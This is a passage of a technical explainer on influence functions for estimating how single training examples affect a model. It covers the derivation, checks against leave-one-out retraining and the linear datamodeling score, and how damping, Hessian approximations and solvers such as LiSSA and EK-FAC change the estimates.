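# How model and training choices change influence-function estimates of training data influence

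## What an influence function estimates and how the estimate is checked

An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how much a single observation affects a fitted model. In machine learning, it estimates how a trained model's error on some example would change if one item had been missing from the training data. The direct way to measure this change is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the item, training again and comparing the two models. This requires a full training run for every item in question, which is practical for a small regression but not for a large neural network with millions of training examples. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the model that has already been trained.

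The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers wanted to know which observations a regression result depended on. Their datasets were small, sometimes a couple of dozen observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning and showed how to compute influence without writing out the enormous matrix in the textbook formula. The method has since been applied to language models with 52 billion parameters, according to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025).

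The target example is the example whose error is under study. It is usually a test example, which the model never saw in training, but it can also be a training example. If it is the same training example whose removal is in question, the result is called that example's self-influence.

### From removal to a formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, the numbers inside it, to make a loss small. The loss on an example z, written L(z, θ), is a number that is large when the model's prediction for z is poor. The training loss R(θ) is the average of the losses on the n training examples. Its gradient, ∇R, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Its Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast those slopes change as the parameters change. Training ideally ends at a minimum of R, written θ̂, where every slope is zero.

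Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus needs a gradual one. So the derivation gives the example z a little extra weight ε, and lets θ(ε) stand for the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss. At ε = −1/n the extra term exactly cancels the share of z in the average, which amounts to removing z. For any ε in between, the minimum is again a place where the gradient is zero:

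∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight. Removal means a step of −1/n, so the two minus signs cancel and the parameters change by approximately (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). One more application of the chain rule turns the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on a target example t:

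influence score = (1/n) · ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂).

The superscript ᵀ means that the two gradients combine into a single number. Reading from the right, the training gradient measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the training loss is flat because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples very little. The target gradient then measures how steeply the target's loss responds to that change.

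Koh and Liang tested whether the influence function needs all of its terms, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, the estimates marked every training image with the target's label as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, even though many harmful images shared the target's label. They also overestimated the influence of many images that had almost none when they left out the factor that reflects how badly the model fits the training image.

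Papers differ in the sign they give influence scores. From here on, a positive score means that removing the training example would raise the loss on the target, so the example was helping, and a negative score means the opposite. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign but omits the factor 1/n, which doesn't affect rankings. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is the effect of giving an example more weight, which has the opposite sign. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review, follows them, so a positive value there marks a harmful example.

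An example from Koh and Liang's paper shows what the signs mean. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing young patients until only four children under ten remained, three of whom had returned. The model made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of these children, picked at random, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The training child who had not returned had a strongly positive score in the removal sign, and the other three had strongly negative scores.

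### What the derivation takes for granted

The loss must be twice differentiable for the Hessian to exist. It must also be strictly convex, meaning it forms a single bowl with no flat floor, which guarantees one minimum and an invertible Hessian. Training must have fully converged, because the derivation starts from a gradient of exactly zero. Even then, the formula is approximate, because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight to the finite change of removing the example.

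Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually don't meet these conditions, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the matrix can be inverted.

Koh and Liang showed that differentiability matters even for simple models, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. The straight pieces have no curvature, so the Hessian did not reflect how close an example lay to the kink, and the formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they kept the trained model but computed influence from a slightly rounded version of the loss, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.95.

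### Three points and a line

The formula can be checked by hand on a line through the origin, y = θx, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 8/14, or about 0.571. With a loss of ½(y − θx)² per point, the gradient for a point is −x times its residual (the observed y minus the fitted one), and the second derivative is x². The Hessian of the average loss is therefore 14/3, and the estimated change in θ from removing a point is that point's gradient divided by 14.

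| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Estimated change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.429 | 0.071 | −0.031 | −0.033 |
| (2, 2) | 0.857 | 0.286 | −0.122 | −0.171 |
| (3, 1) | −0.714 | 0.643 | +0.153 | +0.429 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but all of them are too small, and the last is much too small. This is because the formula still uses the full dataset's curvature after a point is removed. The point (3, 1) supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature in this problem, so removing it leaves 5, and the slope moves 14/5 = 2.8 times as far as the formula predicts. Statisticians call a point's share of the curvature its leverage, h. In least squares, the exact change is the estimate divided by 1 − h, which accounts for the whole gap in each row of the table.

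The scores also underestimate the changes in loss. The self-influence scores of the three points are 0.013, 0.210 and 0.328, while removing each point actually increases its loss by 0.015, 0.353 and 1.745. The score for the effect of removing (3, 1) on the loss at (2, 2) is −0.262, while that loss actually falls by 0.367, because the refitted line passes exactly through the two remaining points. Self-influence scores, unlike scores between different examples, cannot be negative under the assumptions above, since removing an example never makes the model fit that example better.

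The correction matters more when there are more parameters relative to the number of examples. In ordinary least squares the leverages add up to the number of parameters (here, one), so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With far more examples than parameters, this average is close to zero and the correction hardly matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, examined the opposite case. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on five datasets of images, text and sound, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the model each time. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal. Dividing each example's estimate by its own 1 − h brought the predictions close to the refitted values in nearly all cases.

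So influence scores can rank examples well even when they estimate the size of each example's effect poorly. The ranking can also be wrong, because the correction depends on each example's leverage. If two examples have similar scores, the one with higher leverage has the larger true effect.

### The first checks against retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining, and their results shaped researchers' expectations for years. Their first test used logistic regression to classify the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They chose one test image that the model misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. This model satisfies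 the method's assumptions, and it had about seven training images per parameter, which keeps the leverage of a typical image low.

The second, harder test used a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had only 2,616 parameters because it had to be retrained many times. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss curves downward), so the influence calculation used damping of 0.01. Over the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

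That number is encouraging, but the test design favoured the method in two ways. First, Koh and Liang picked the images by their scores, so the test could not detect an image with a small score and a large real effect. Second, after each removal they trained the network for another 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. This keeps the new model near the old one and leaves out the randomness of a fresh start, which is a large part of the problem.

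*LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out test that avoids both difficulties. The test uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained on a fixed set of 1,024 text sequences. Before computing any scores, the experimenters drew 50 of these sequences at random. They then trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different one of the drawn sequences. They did this for each of 50 seeds. A seed is the number that sets a run's random starting parameters and data order, so these were the same for all runs within a seed. Measuring the effect of 50 removals took 2,550 training runs on a small model and a very small dataset.

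### Correlations and the linear datamodeling score

Most checks report a correlation, either Pearson or Spearman. Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely they follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two sets agree in order. Both run from −1 to 1. Either can be high even when some estimates are the wrong size. In the three-point example, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and exact changes is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99, even though one of the three estimates is too small by a factor of 2.8.

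Because removing a single example has such a small effect, researchers now usually remove many at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard measure. To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For a given target example, they then compare the output of each retrained model with a prediction made by adding up influence scores. In the removal sign, the scores of the left-out examples add up to a predicted rise in the target's loss. *TRAK* instead adds up the scores of the examples that stay in, which gives the same ranking once the signs match, because the two sums add up to the same total for every subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs across the subsets, averaged over many targets.

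Park and colleagues considered 100 to 500 retrained models enough for a stable LDS. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses the same procedure with 100 subsets, several training runs per subset with different seeds, and up to 2,000 targets. Each retrained model uses the same optimiser and number of passes through the data as the original, so each LDS is specific to one training setup.

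Adding up individual influence scores can miss joint effects between training examples. Suppose a training set holds two copies of the same unusual example. Removing either copy changes little because the other remains, but removing both may change a great deal, and the sum of two small scores will not reflect that. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, on a task with eight groups of training data, predictions that allowed for joint effects ranked the retraining outcomes better than sums of individual scores did. The paper also points out that rank correlation ignores the size of predicted changes. The LDS would therefore be the same if every influence score were ten times too small.

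The LDS is sensitive to errors of size that affect some examples and not others. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that a single greatly inflated score enters the sum for every subset containing that example and can spoil the ranking of all those subsets. Such errors have less effect on a test that removes only the top-ranked examples, retrains the model, and checks whether the prediction changes as expected, or counts how many removals it takes to flip the prediction. Someone who wants to find the few examples behind one mistake may care more about that test than about the LDS.

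Other checks do not compare influence scores with the loss of a retrained model. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, then used self-influence to look for the wrong labels. Inspecting emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than inspecting those with the highest training loss first or choosing emails at random. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether high scores identified those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Such results help show whether the scores are useful, but they are weaker evidence that a score equals the effect of removal, which the formula is supposed to estimate.

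### When retraining gives a different answer each time

Two networks trained on identical data with different seeds end up with different parameters and somewhat different losses, so the "true" effect of removing an example is not one number. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating it as a shift in the distribution of possible models. The natural counterpart of an influence score is the shift in the average, which they call mean influence, but the average can hide other large changes in the distribution. In a small regression they built, removing one training point moved the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

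This randomness also distorts the measuring stick. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, split each retrained model's output into a part that depends on the data subset and a part that is noise from the seed. If λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the part that depends on the data, and each subset gets R training runs, then

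measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It was 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With five runs per subset, a common choice, a true correlation of 0.50 would show up as about 0.39 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.49 for BERT, even though the influence scores would be equally good. These figures are for the Pearson version of the LDS; the Spearman version shrinks in a similar way. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, but most published values are uncorrected, so a training choice that only makes runs noisier will look as if it made the influence estimates worse.

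### Fidelity and agreement

The discussion so far concerns fidelity, which is how well influence scores match the effects that retraining measures. Agreement is how similar the influence rankings from two separately trained models are. It can be measured with a Spearman correlation between the two lists of scores, or by counting how many examples appear near the top of both. Measuring agreement takes much less computation than measuring fidelity because it needs no leave-one-out retraining, but low agreement does not by itself show that the scores are wrong.

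The three points show why that does not follow. If the line has an intercept, the model becomes y = a + θx and the best-fit slope is zero. Removing (1, 1) then changes the slope by −1, removing (3, 1) changes it by +1, and removing (2, 2) does not change it. Without the intercept, removing (2, 2) changed the slope about five times as much as removing (1, 1) did, so adding one parameter changed the points' actual influence on the slope.

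It has also changed the error of the estimate. The influence function puts the three changes in slope at −1/6, 0 and +1/6. The two nonzero estimates are now too small by a factor of six, because each end point has a leverage of 5/6. The order is still correct, so fidelity measured by rank is 1 for both models. Both rankings are correct, but the rank agreement between them is only 0.5 because the models differ.

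Conversely, two models may produce nearly identical rankings because the same shortcut in the calculation, such as a crude approximation of the Hessian, biases both sets of scores in the same way. Vary and colleagues' account of noise also applies here, since scores computed from a single trained model vary with its seed. If c is the ratio of that noise's variance to the variance of the stable part of the scores, two models trained in the same way but with different seeds should give summed predictions with a correlation of about 1/(1 + c). A high correlation would show that the scores are repeatable, but their stable part could still be far from the true effect.

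A change to the architecture, optimiser or regularisation can therefore change the true influence, the error of the estimate, or both. Telling these apart requires retraining with examples left out under each setting, using enough seeds to distinguish an effect from noise. Comparing the rankings before and after the change does not show whether the true influence or the error changed.

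## Inverting the Hessian: damping, approximations and solvers

Computing influence scores for a neural network requires choosing how to invert the Hessian or what to use in its place. These choices come after training, so they cannot change which training examples really matter to the model, but they can change the scores enough to alter the examples' ranking.

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the training loss along it. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its component along each direction by the curvature there. A direction with curvature 10 therefore gets a weight of 0.1, and one with curvature 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. If the curvatures are accurate, flat directions should get large weights, because the parameters move further where the loss is flat. But dividing by a small curvature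 also magnifies any error in it. An error of 0.001 in a curvature of 10 changes that direction's weight by 0.01%, while the same error in a curvature of 0.001 can halve it.

Damping adds a positive number δ to every eigenvalue, so a direction with curvature μ gets a weight of 1/(μ + δ) instead of 1/μ. This keeps a fraction μ/(μ + δ) of the original weight. Damping of 0.1 removes 1% of the weight at curvature 10, half of it at curvature 0.1 and 99% of it at curvature 0.001.

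### How damping reorders two examples

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its Hessian has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The target gradient is (1, 1). Training example a has gradient (6, 0), and training example b has gradient (0, 0.1). With damping δ, and leaving out the factor 1/n, the scores are 6/(10 + δ) for a and 0.1/(0.1 + δ) for b.

| Damping δ | Score of a | Score of b |
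|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.068 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Without damping, b is the more influential example because its small gradient points in a flat direction. Above a damping of about 0.068, a becomes the more influential example. Very large damping weights every direction almost equally, so the ranking matches that of the plain gradient products, which are 6 for a and 0.1 for b. Some methods get this ranking directly by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shortcut is common but has had mixed results.

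Nothing about the model changes between the rows of the table, so at most one of the two orders can match the effects of retraining. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the curvature of 0.1 is accurate, the undamped order is the better guide. If the true resistance in the second direction is higher than 0.1, some damping brings the score of b closer to the truth. (An L2 penalty during training would be a different matter, since it changes the trained parameters themselves.)

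### Replacing the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues

Damping alone does not always make the Hessian safe to invert. Klochkov and Liu (2024) point out in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that a neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues that are not small. For a direction with curvature −0.1, damping of 0.09 gives a weight of −100 in the inverse, and damping of 0.11 gives +100, so a small change in damping reverses the sign of that direction's contribution.

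The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton matrix. A network's parameters affect the loss only through its outputs, so the Hessian has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the other comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part:

G = average over training examples of J S Jᵀ,

where J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, S has no negative eigenvalues. G therefore has none either, and any positive damping makes it invertible. For logistic regression nothing is lost, because its outputs are linear in the parameters. A deep network's outputs are not, so there G can differ from the Hessian.

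For the same losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. *HyperINF* (2024) uses the related fact that, for such losses, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian in expectation.

Many implementations instead use the "empirical" Fisher matrix, which uses gradients computed with the actual training labels. It requires only ordinary gradients, but it can be quite different from the Gauss-Newton matrix. If a two-class logistic model gives one class a probability of 0.99 for a training example, the Gauss-Newton matrix weights that example's inputs by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, whichever class is correct. The empirical Fisher matrix weights them by 0.01² = 0.0001 if the prediction is right and by 0.99² = 0.98 if it is wrong. A few badly fitted examples can therefore dominate the empirical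 Fisher matrix, and directions that only well-fitted examples constrain will look flatter than they are.

### Conjugate gradient

Even a well-conditioned matrix is hard to store and invert for a large model, because with 7 billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries. The influence formula needs only the product of the inverse with a gradient. Software can multiply the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix by a given vector without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. Iterative solvers use many such products to find the vector u that satisfies (H + δI)u = g, where g is the target gradient. Because H is symmetric, one solution per target is enough, and its dot product with each training gradient gives that example's score.

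Conjugate gradient solves the equation by minimizing a quadratic function. Each step moves in a direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it needs at most one step per parameter, but in practice people stop it much earlier. The user has to choose the damping and the number of steps.

Stopping conjugate gradient too early can reverse a ranking. In the two-parameter example without damping, the first step gives scores of 1.19 for a and 0.02 for b, and the second step gives the correct 0.60 and 1.00. The method also needs a matrix without negative eigenvalues, since otherwise the quadratic function it minimizes has no lowest point. Zhu and Cangelosi add that it assumes products over the full training set. If each product uses a different random batch, the matrix changes between steps, and later steps can undo the progress of earlier ones. But a full pass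 over a large dataset at every step takes a lot of computation.

### LiSSA

LiSSA, the linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm, works with small random batches. It starts from a guess u and repeats

u ← u − η[(G̃ + δI)u − g],

where G̃ is the curvature matrix for the current batch and η is a step size. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) contains a proof that this is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, applied to the quadratic bowl. LiSSA therefore has the same kinds of settings as a training run: step size, batch size and number of steps.

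If the step size exceeds 2/(largest eigenvalue + δ), each step overshoots further in the steepest direction and the error grows without bound. The usual condition is stricter, limiting the step size to about half that, 1/(largest eigenvalue + δ). Steps that small make slow progress where the loss is flat. In the two-parameter example, with no damping, a step size of 0.05, full batches and a start from zero, a reaches its correct score of 0.60 well within 100 steps. By then b has reached only 0.39, and it takes 500 steps to reach 0.92. Stopping at 100 steps therefore ranks a above b, as damping would. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives the general rule that stopping after J steps with step size η acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(ηJ), which is 0.2 for the 100 steps here.

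Batch size affects whether LiSSA converges, as well as how noisy its estimates are. In the form that Koh and Liang introduced, LiSSA could use a single training example per step. Klochkov and Liu proved that too small a batch can prevent convergence even when the step size satisfies the usual condition. They recommend a step size η of 1/(largest eigenvalue + δ), a batch of at least about twice the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) divided by the largest eigenvalue, and around 2/(δη) steps. Both the trace and the largest eigenvalue can be estimated from matrix-vector products, so these settings can be calculated instead of found by trial and error. With damping δ = 5.0, the rule gives the following values, where batch size is measured in images for ResNet-18 and in tokens (word pieces) for the language models.

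| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1, 7 billion parameters | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

The minimum batch size is easy to meet with language models, because a single text sequence usually has more tokens than the minimum. On ResNet-18, LiSSA's scores settled faster with batches of 100 or 200 than with batches of 10, even when Klochkov and Liu averaged ten runs with batches of 10.

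The damping of 5.0 is stronger than it looks. The eigenvalues that Klochkov and Liu report for Llama-1 average about 0.000006 and sum to about 40,000, so at most 8,000 of the model's 7 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. In nearly all the others, the damping is much larger than the curvature, and the inverse just divides by about 5. At this setting, the inverse mainly affects the ranking by suppressing a small number of very steep directions.

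That may still be useful. Klochkov and Liu compared the OPT model's gradients for ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, with and without the damped inverse. Without it, the gradients of unrelated sentences were generally more similar. They suggest that the steepest directions carry general features of language, such as sentence structure, while flatter ones carry specific content. Twenty sentences are too few to establish that explanation, but they show that the inverse changes which texts count as similar even under heavy damping.

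Klochkov and Liu also compared LiSSA's scores with the results of fine-tuning runs that gave one training image very slightly more weight while holding the model close to its trained state. They used 25 training images and 500 test images on each of two image networks. The scores matched the fine-tuning results for some training images, and for others both were too close to zero to distinguish. For a third group both were large but disagreed. Klochkov and Liu attribute this disagreement to fine-tuning that moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation, a problem that a better solver would not fix.

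### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the long iteration by assuming a simpler structure for the Gauss-Newton matrix. It sets the curvature between layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, an example's weight gradient is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so two small matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients, determine the block's eigenvectors. It then measures the curvature along each eigenvector from training data, adds the damping, and divides the gradient's component along that eigenvector by the sum.

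The savings are large. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, used EK-FAC on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. Its first layer connects 784 pixels to 128 units and has about 100,000 weights, so that layer's block has about 10 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 630,000. Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse.

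EK-FAC's approximations introduce a bias that more computing cannot remove. The bias is worst in convolutional layers, where EK-FAC also assumes that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics everywhere. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, a method that measures how much this bias matters. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with LiSSA-style steps that use actual Gauss-Newton products. It also rescales each step with the EK-FAC inverse, so that flat directions converge almost as quickly as steep ones. It usually needed fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked on all four datasets in the speed comparison, while the best step size for plain LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1.

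With the same damping for both methods, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6. The 0.6 also reflects averaging ASTRA's scores over several separately trained models, so not all of the gain comes from the solver. Even so, a low LDS for a convolutional network may be due more to EK-FAC than to influence functions themselves.

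A further experiment in the same paper shows that the accuracy depends partly on flat directions, where the curvature is low. The researchers computed scores for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with a small damping of 0.0001, then kept only the part of each solution in directions above a chosen curvature. The LDS fell substantially when they kept only the steep directions, and it continued to rise as the solver made progress in the flat ones.

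This experiment is evidence against methods that save memory by keeping only the steepest directions, since they give flat directions no weight. It does not necessarily count against damping. Damping reduces the weight of flat directions the most, but it only caps the weight at 1/δ, and flat directions still receive more weight than steep ones.

### Random projection

Another way to save memory is to shorten the gradients. A random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix P, which shortens each one from millions of numbers to a few hundred or a few thousand and roughly preserves the products between gradients. The Fisher matrix of the shortened gradients is then small enough to invert directly. Park and colleagues' TRAK works this way, as does LoGra, which projects the gradients of each layer. Heo and colleagues used LoGra for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Extracting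 LoGra gradients for about 270,000 training examples took them 22 GPU-hours.

The two main settings are the projection dimension, which is the length of the shortened gradients, and the damping. If the dimension is too small, different gradients become hard to tell apart. A larger dimension preserves more detail but includes more directions with almost no curvature, where the inverse magnifies errors. A standard guarantee that the projection preserves the curvatures requires a dimension proportional to the number of training examples, so a few thousand dimensions are too few for that guarantee on a large dataset.

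### Which layers to include

Users can also save computation by taking gradients from only some of the layers. This changes what is being estimated, because it treats the parameters in the omitted layers as fixed when a training example is removed. If the two parameters in the earlier example belonged to different layers, using only the first layer would give scores of 0.60 for a and 0 for b, and using only the second would give 0 for a and 1.00 for b.

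Studies differ in which layers they include. As Klochkov and Liu note, a 2023 study of large language models by Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP layers, leaving out the attention layers, which combine information from different words. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used only the last layer when inverting the Hessian explicitly, because the full matrix did not fit in memory. In a classifier, the last layer's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the features from the earlier layers. Last-layer scores therefore reflect whether two examples have similar features and errors, but not how a training example helped shape those features. Wang and colleagues did not test other choices of layer, so their results do not show how much this omission worsens the estimates.

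### The 2025 sweep

Wang and colleagues tested almost everything else. They computed influence functions in three ways (explicit inversion, conjugate gradient and LiSSA) and also ran TRAK, LoGra and TracIn, a method that adds up plain gradient products from several points in training. They used an MLP trained on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 (two of CIFAR-10's classes) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. In each experiment they varied one or two settings, left the others at their default values and measured the LDS against 50 retrained models. That is fewer than the 100 to 500 that Park and colleagues recommend, so small differences may be noise.

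Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of the conjugate-gradient version. However, its default limit was ten steps, and the solver needs more steps to converge when damping is lower. Part of the gain may therefore come from the solver getting closer to convergence within the limit, rather than from a more suitable damping value.

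Damping also interacted with the projection dimension. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall as the dimension grew, even though longer projected gradients should retain more information. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, where TRAK's default damping was zero, TRAK did poorly at a dimension of 8,192 with little damping, but with enough damping the higher dimension gave the better LDS. Insufficient damping therefore explains the earlier fall in LDS, and tuning the two settings separately can lead to the wrong choice for both.

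LDS also depended on which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) supplied the parameters and gradients. On MNIST, the checkpoint from the fifth pass through the data gave the best LDS, but the same choice did poorly for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. In some cases a later checkpoint gave a worse LDS than an earlier one, which is surprising because the influence formula assumes that training has finished. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open.

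Heo and colleagues found that damping mattered much less over a narrower range of values. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, then removed groups of 400 training images for which the model made similar predictions. After retraining from scratch, they compared the change in average test loss with summed influence scores at five damping values from 0.005 to 0.1. The correlation varied somewhat over this range for ordinary influence functions, but stayed nearly constant when they added a term for the joint effect of pairs of examples. A different correction, which estimates the change in the parameters more precisely, became clearly worse on MNIST as damping rose.

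The two sweeps are compatible because Heo and colleagues' lowest damping value was 50 times the one at which Wang and colleagues' conjugate-gradient scores did poorly. A damping value that works in one experiment does not necessarily work in another. Heo and colleagues used 0.01 for these predictions but 0.5 when they used influence to select training data for similar MLPs.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

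Tuning the damping by LDS requires the retraining that influence functions are supposed to replace, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quantity they could compute from the trained model alone. They noticed that LDS usually rises with damping to a single peak and then falls, so the best damping is where the slope of that curve is zero. They analysed the Pearson version of LDS, which has a well-defined slope, for scores based on the empirical Fisher matrix F. Under several technical assumptions, they proved that it initially rises with damping.

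They then derived a condition that guarantees a rising curve, in the form of one quantity being larger than another. The first depends on the outputs of retrained models. The second does not. With g now standing for the gradient of the model's output on a target, it is

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃), where tₖ = gᵀ (F + δI)⁻ᵏ F g.

ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when damping is large enough to make the damped curvatures nearly equal in all directions where the target's gradient is nonzero, and it is lower when those curvatures are very uneven. The rule is to compute ξ for a set of validation examples at several damping values and pick the damping value whose average ξ is closest to 0.5.

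Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 empirically rather than deriving it from the theory. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since ξ changes quickly with damping in that range. They tested the rule in six settings: logistic regression on MNIST with and without projection, an MLP on MNIST with two projection dimensions, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a transformer trained on piano music. In general, the chosen damping gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases it came close to the best LDS on the curve. They also tried setting the damping to a fixed percentile of F's eigenvalues, but no single percentile worked consistently.

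The rule worked for TRAK as well as for the empirical-Fisher scores it came from. Wang and colleagues did not test it on GPT-2, or with conjugate gradient, LiSSA or EK-FAC. For those methods, a user who lacks the compute to retrain can at least check whether the top-ranked examples stay the same at several damping values. If they change, the ranking depends on the damping, though a stable ranking could still be wrong.

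## Why the estimate can differ from retraining a neural network

An influence score can differ from the result of leave-one-out retraining even when the solver inverts the matrix exactly. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes measured after retraining. The Pearson correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, where the scores were practically useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

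Bae and colleagues move from retraining from scratch to the influence score through a series of procedures, changing one thing at each step. The distance between the results before and after each change measures one of five parts of the total difference: the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearisation error and the solver error. They use "gap" where the two procedures address different questions and "error" where one approximates the other inaccurately.

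### Where retraining starts

Retraining can start from the original random parameters (a cold start) or continue from the trained parameters (a warm start). The trained parameters may not be a true minimum, so they are written θₛ from here on. The influence formula extrapolates from θₛ, so it is closer to a warm start. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, both starts lead to the same parameters because the loss has only one minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the starting point helps determine which one it reaches.

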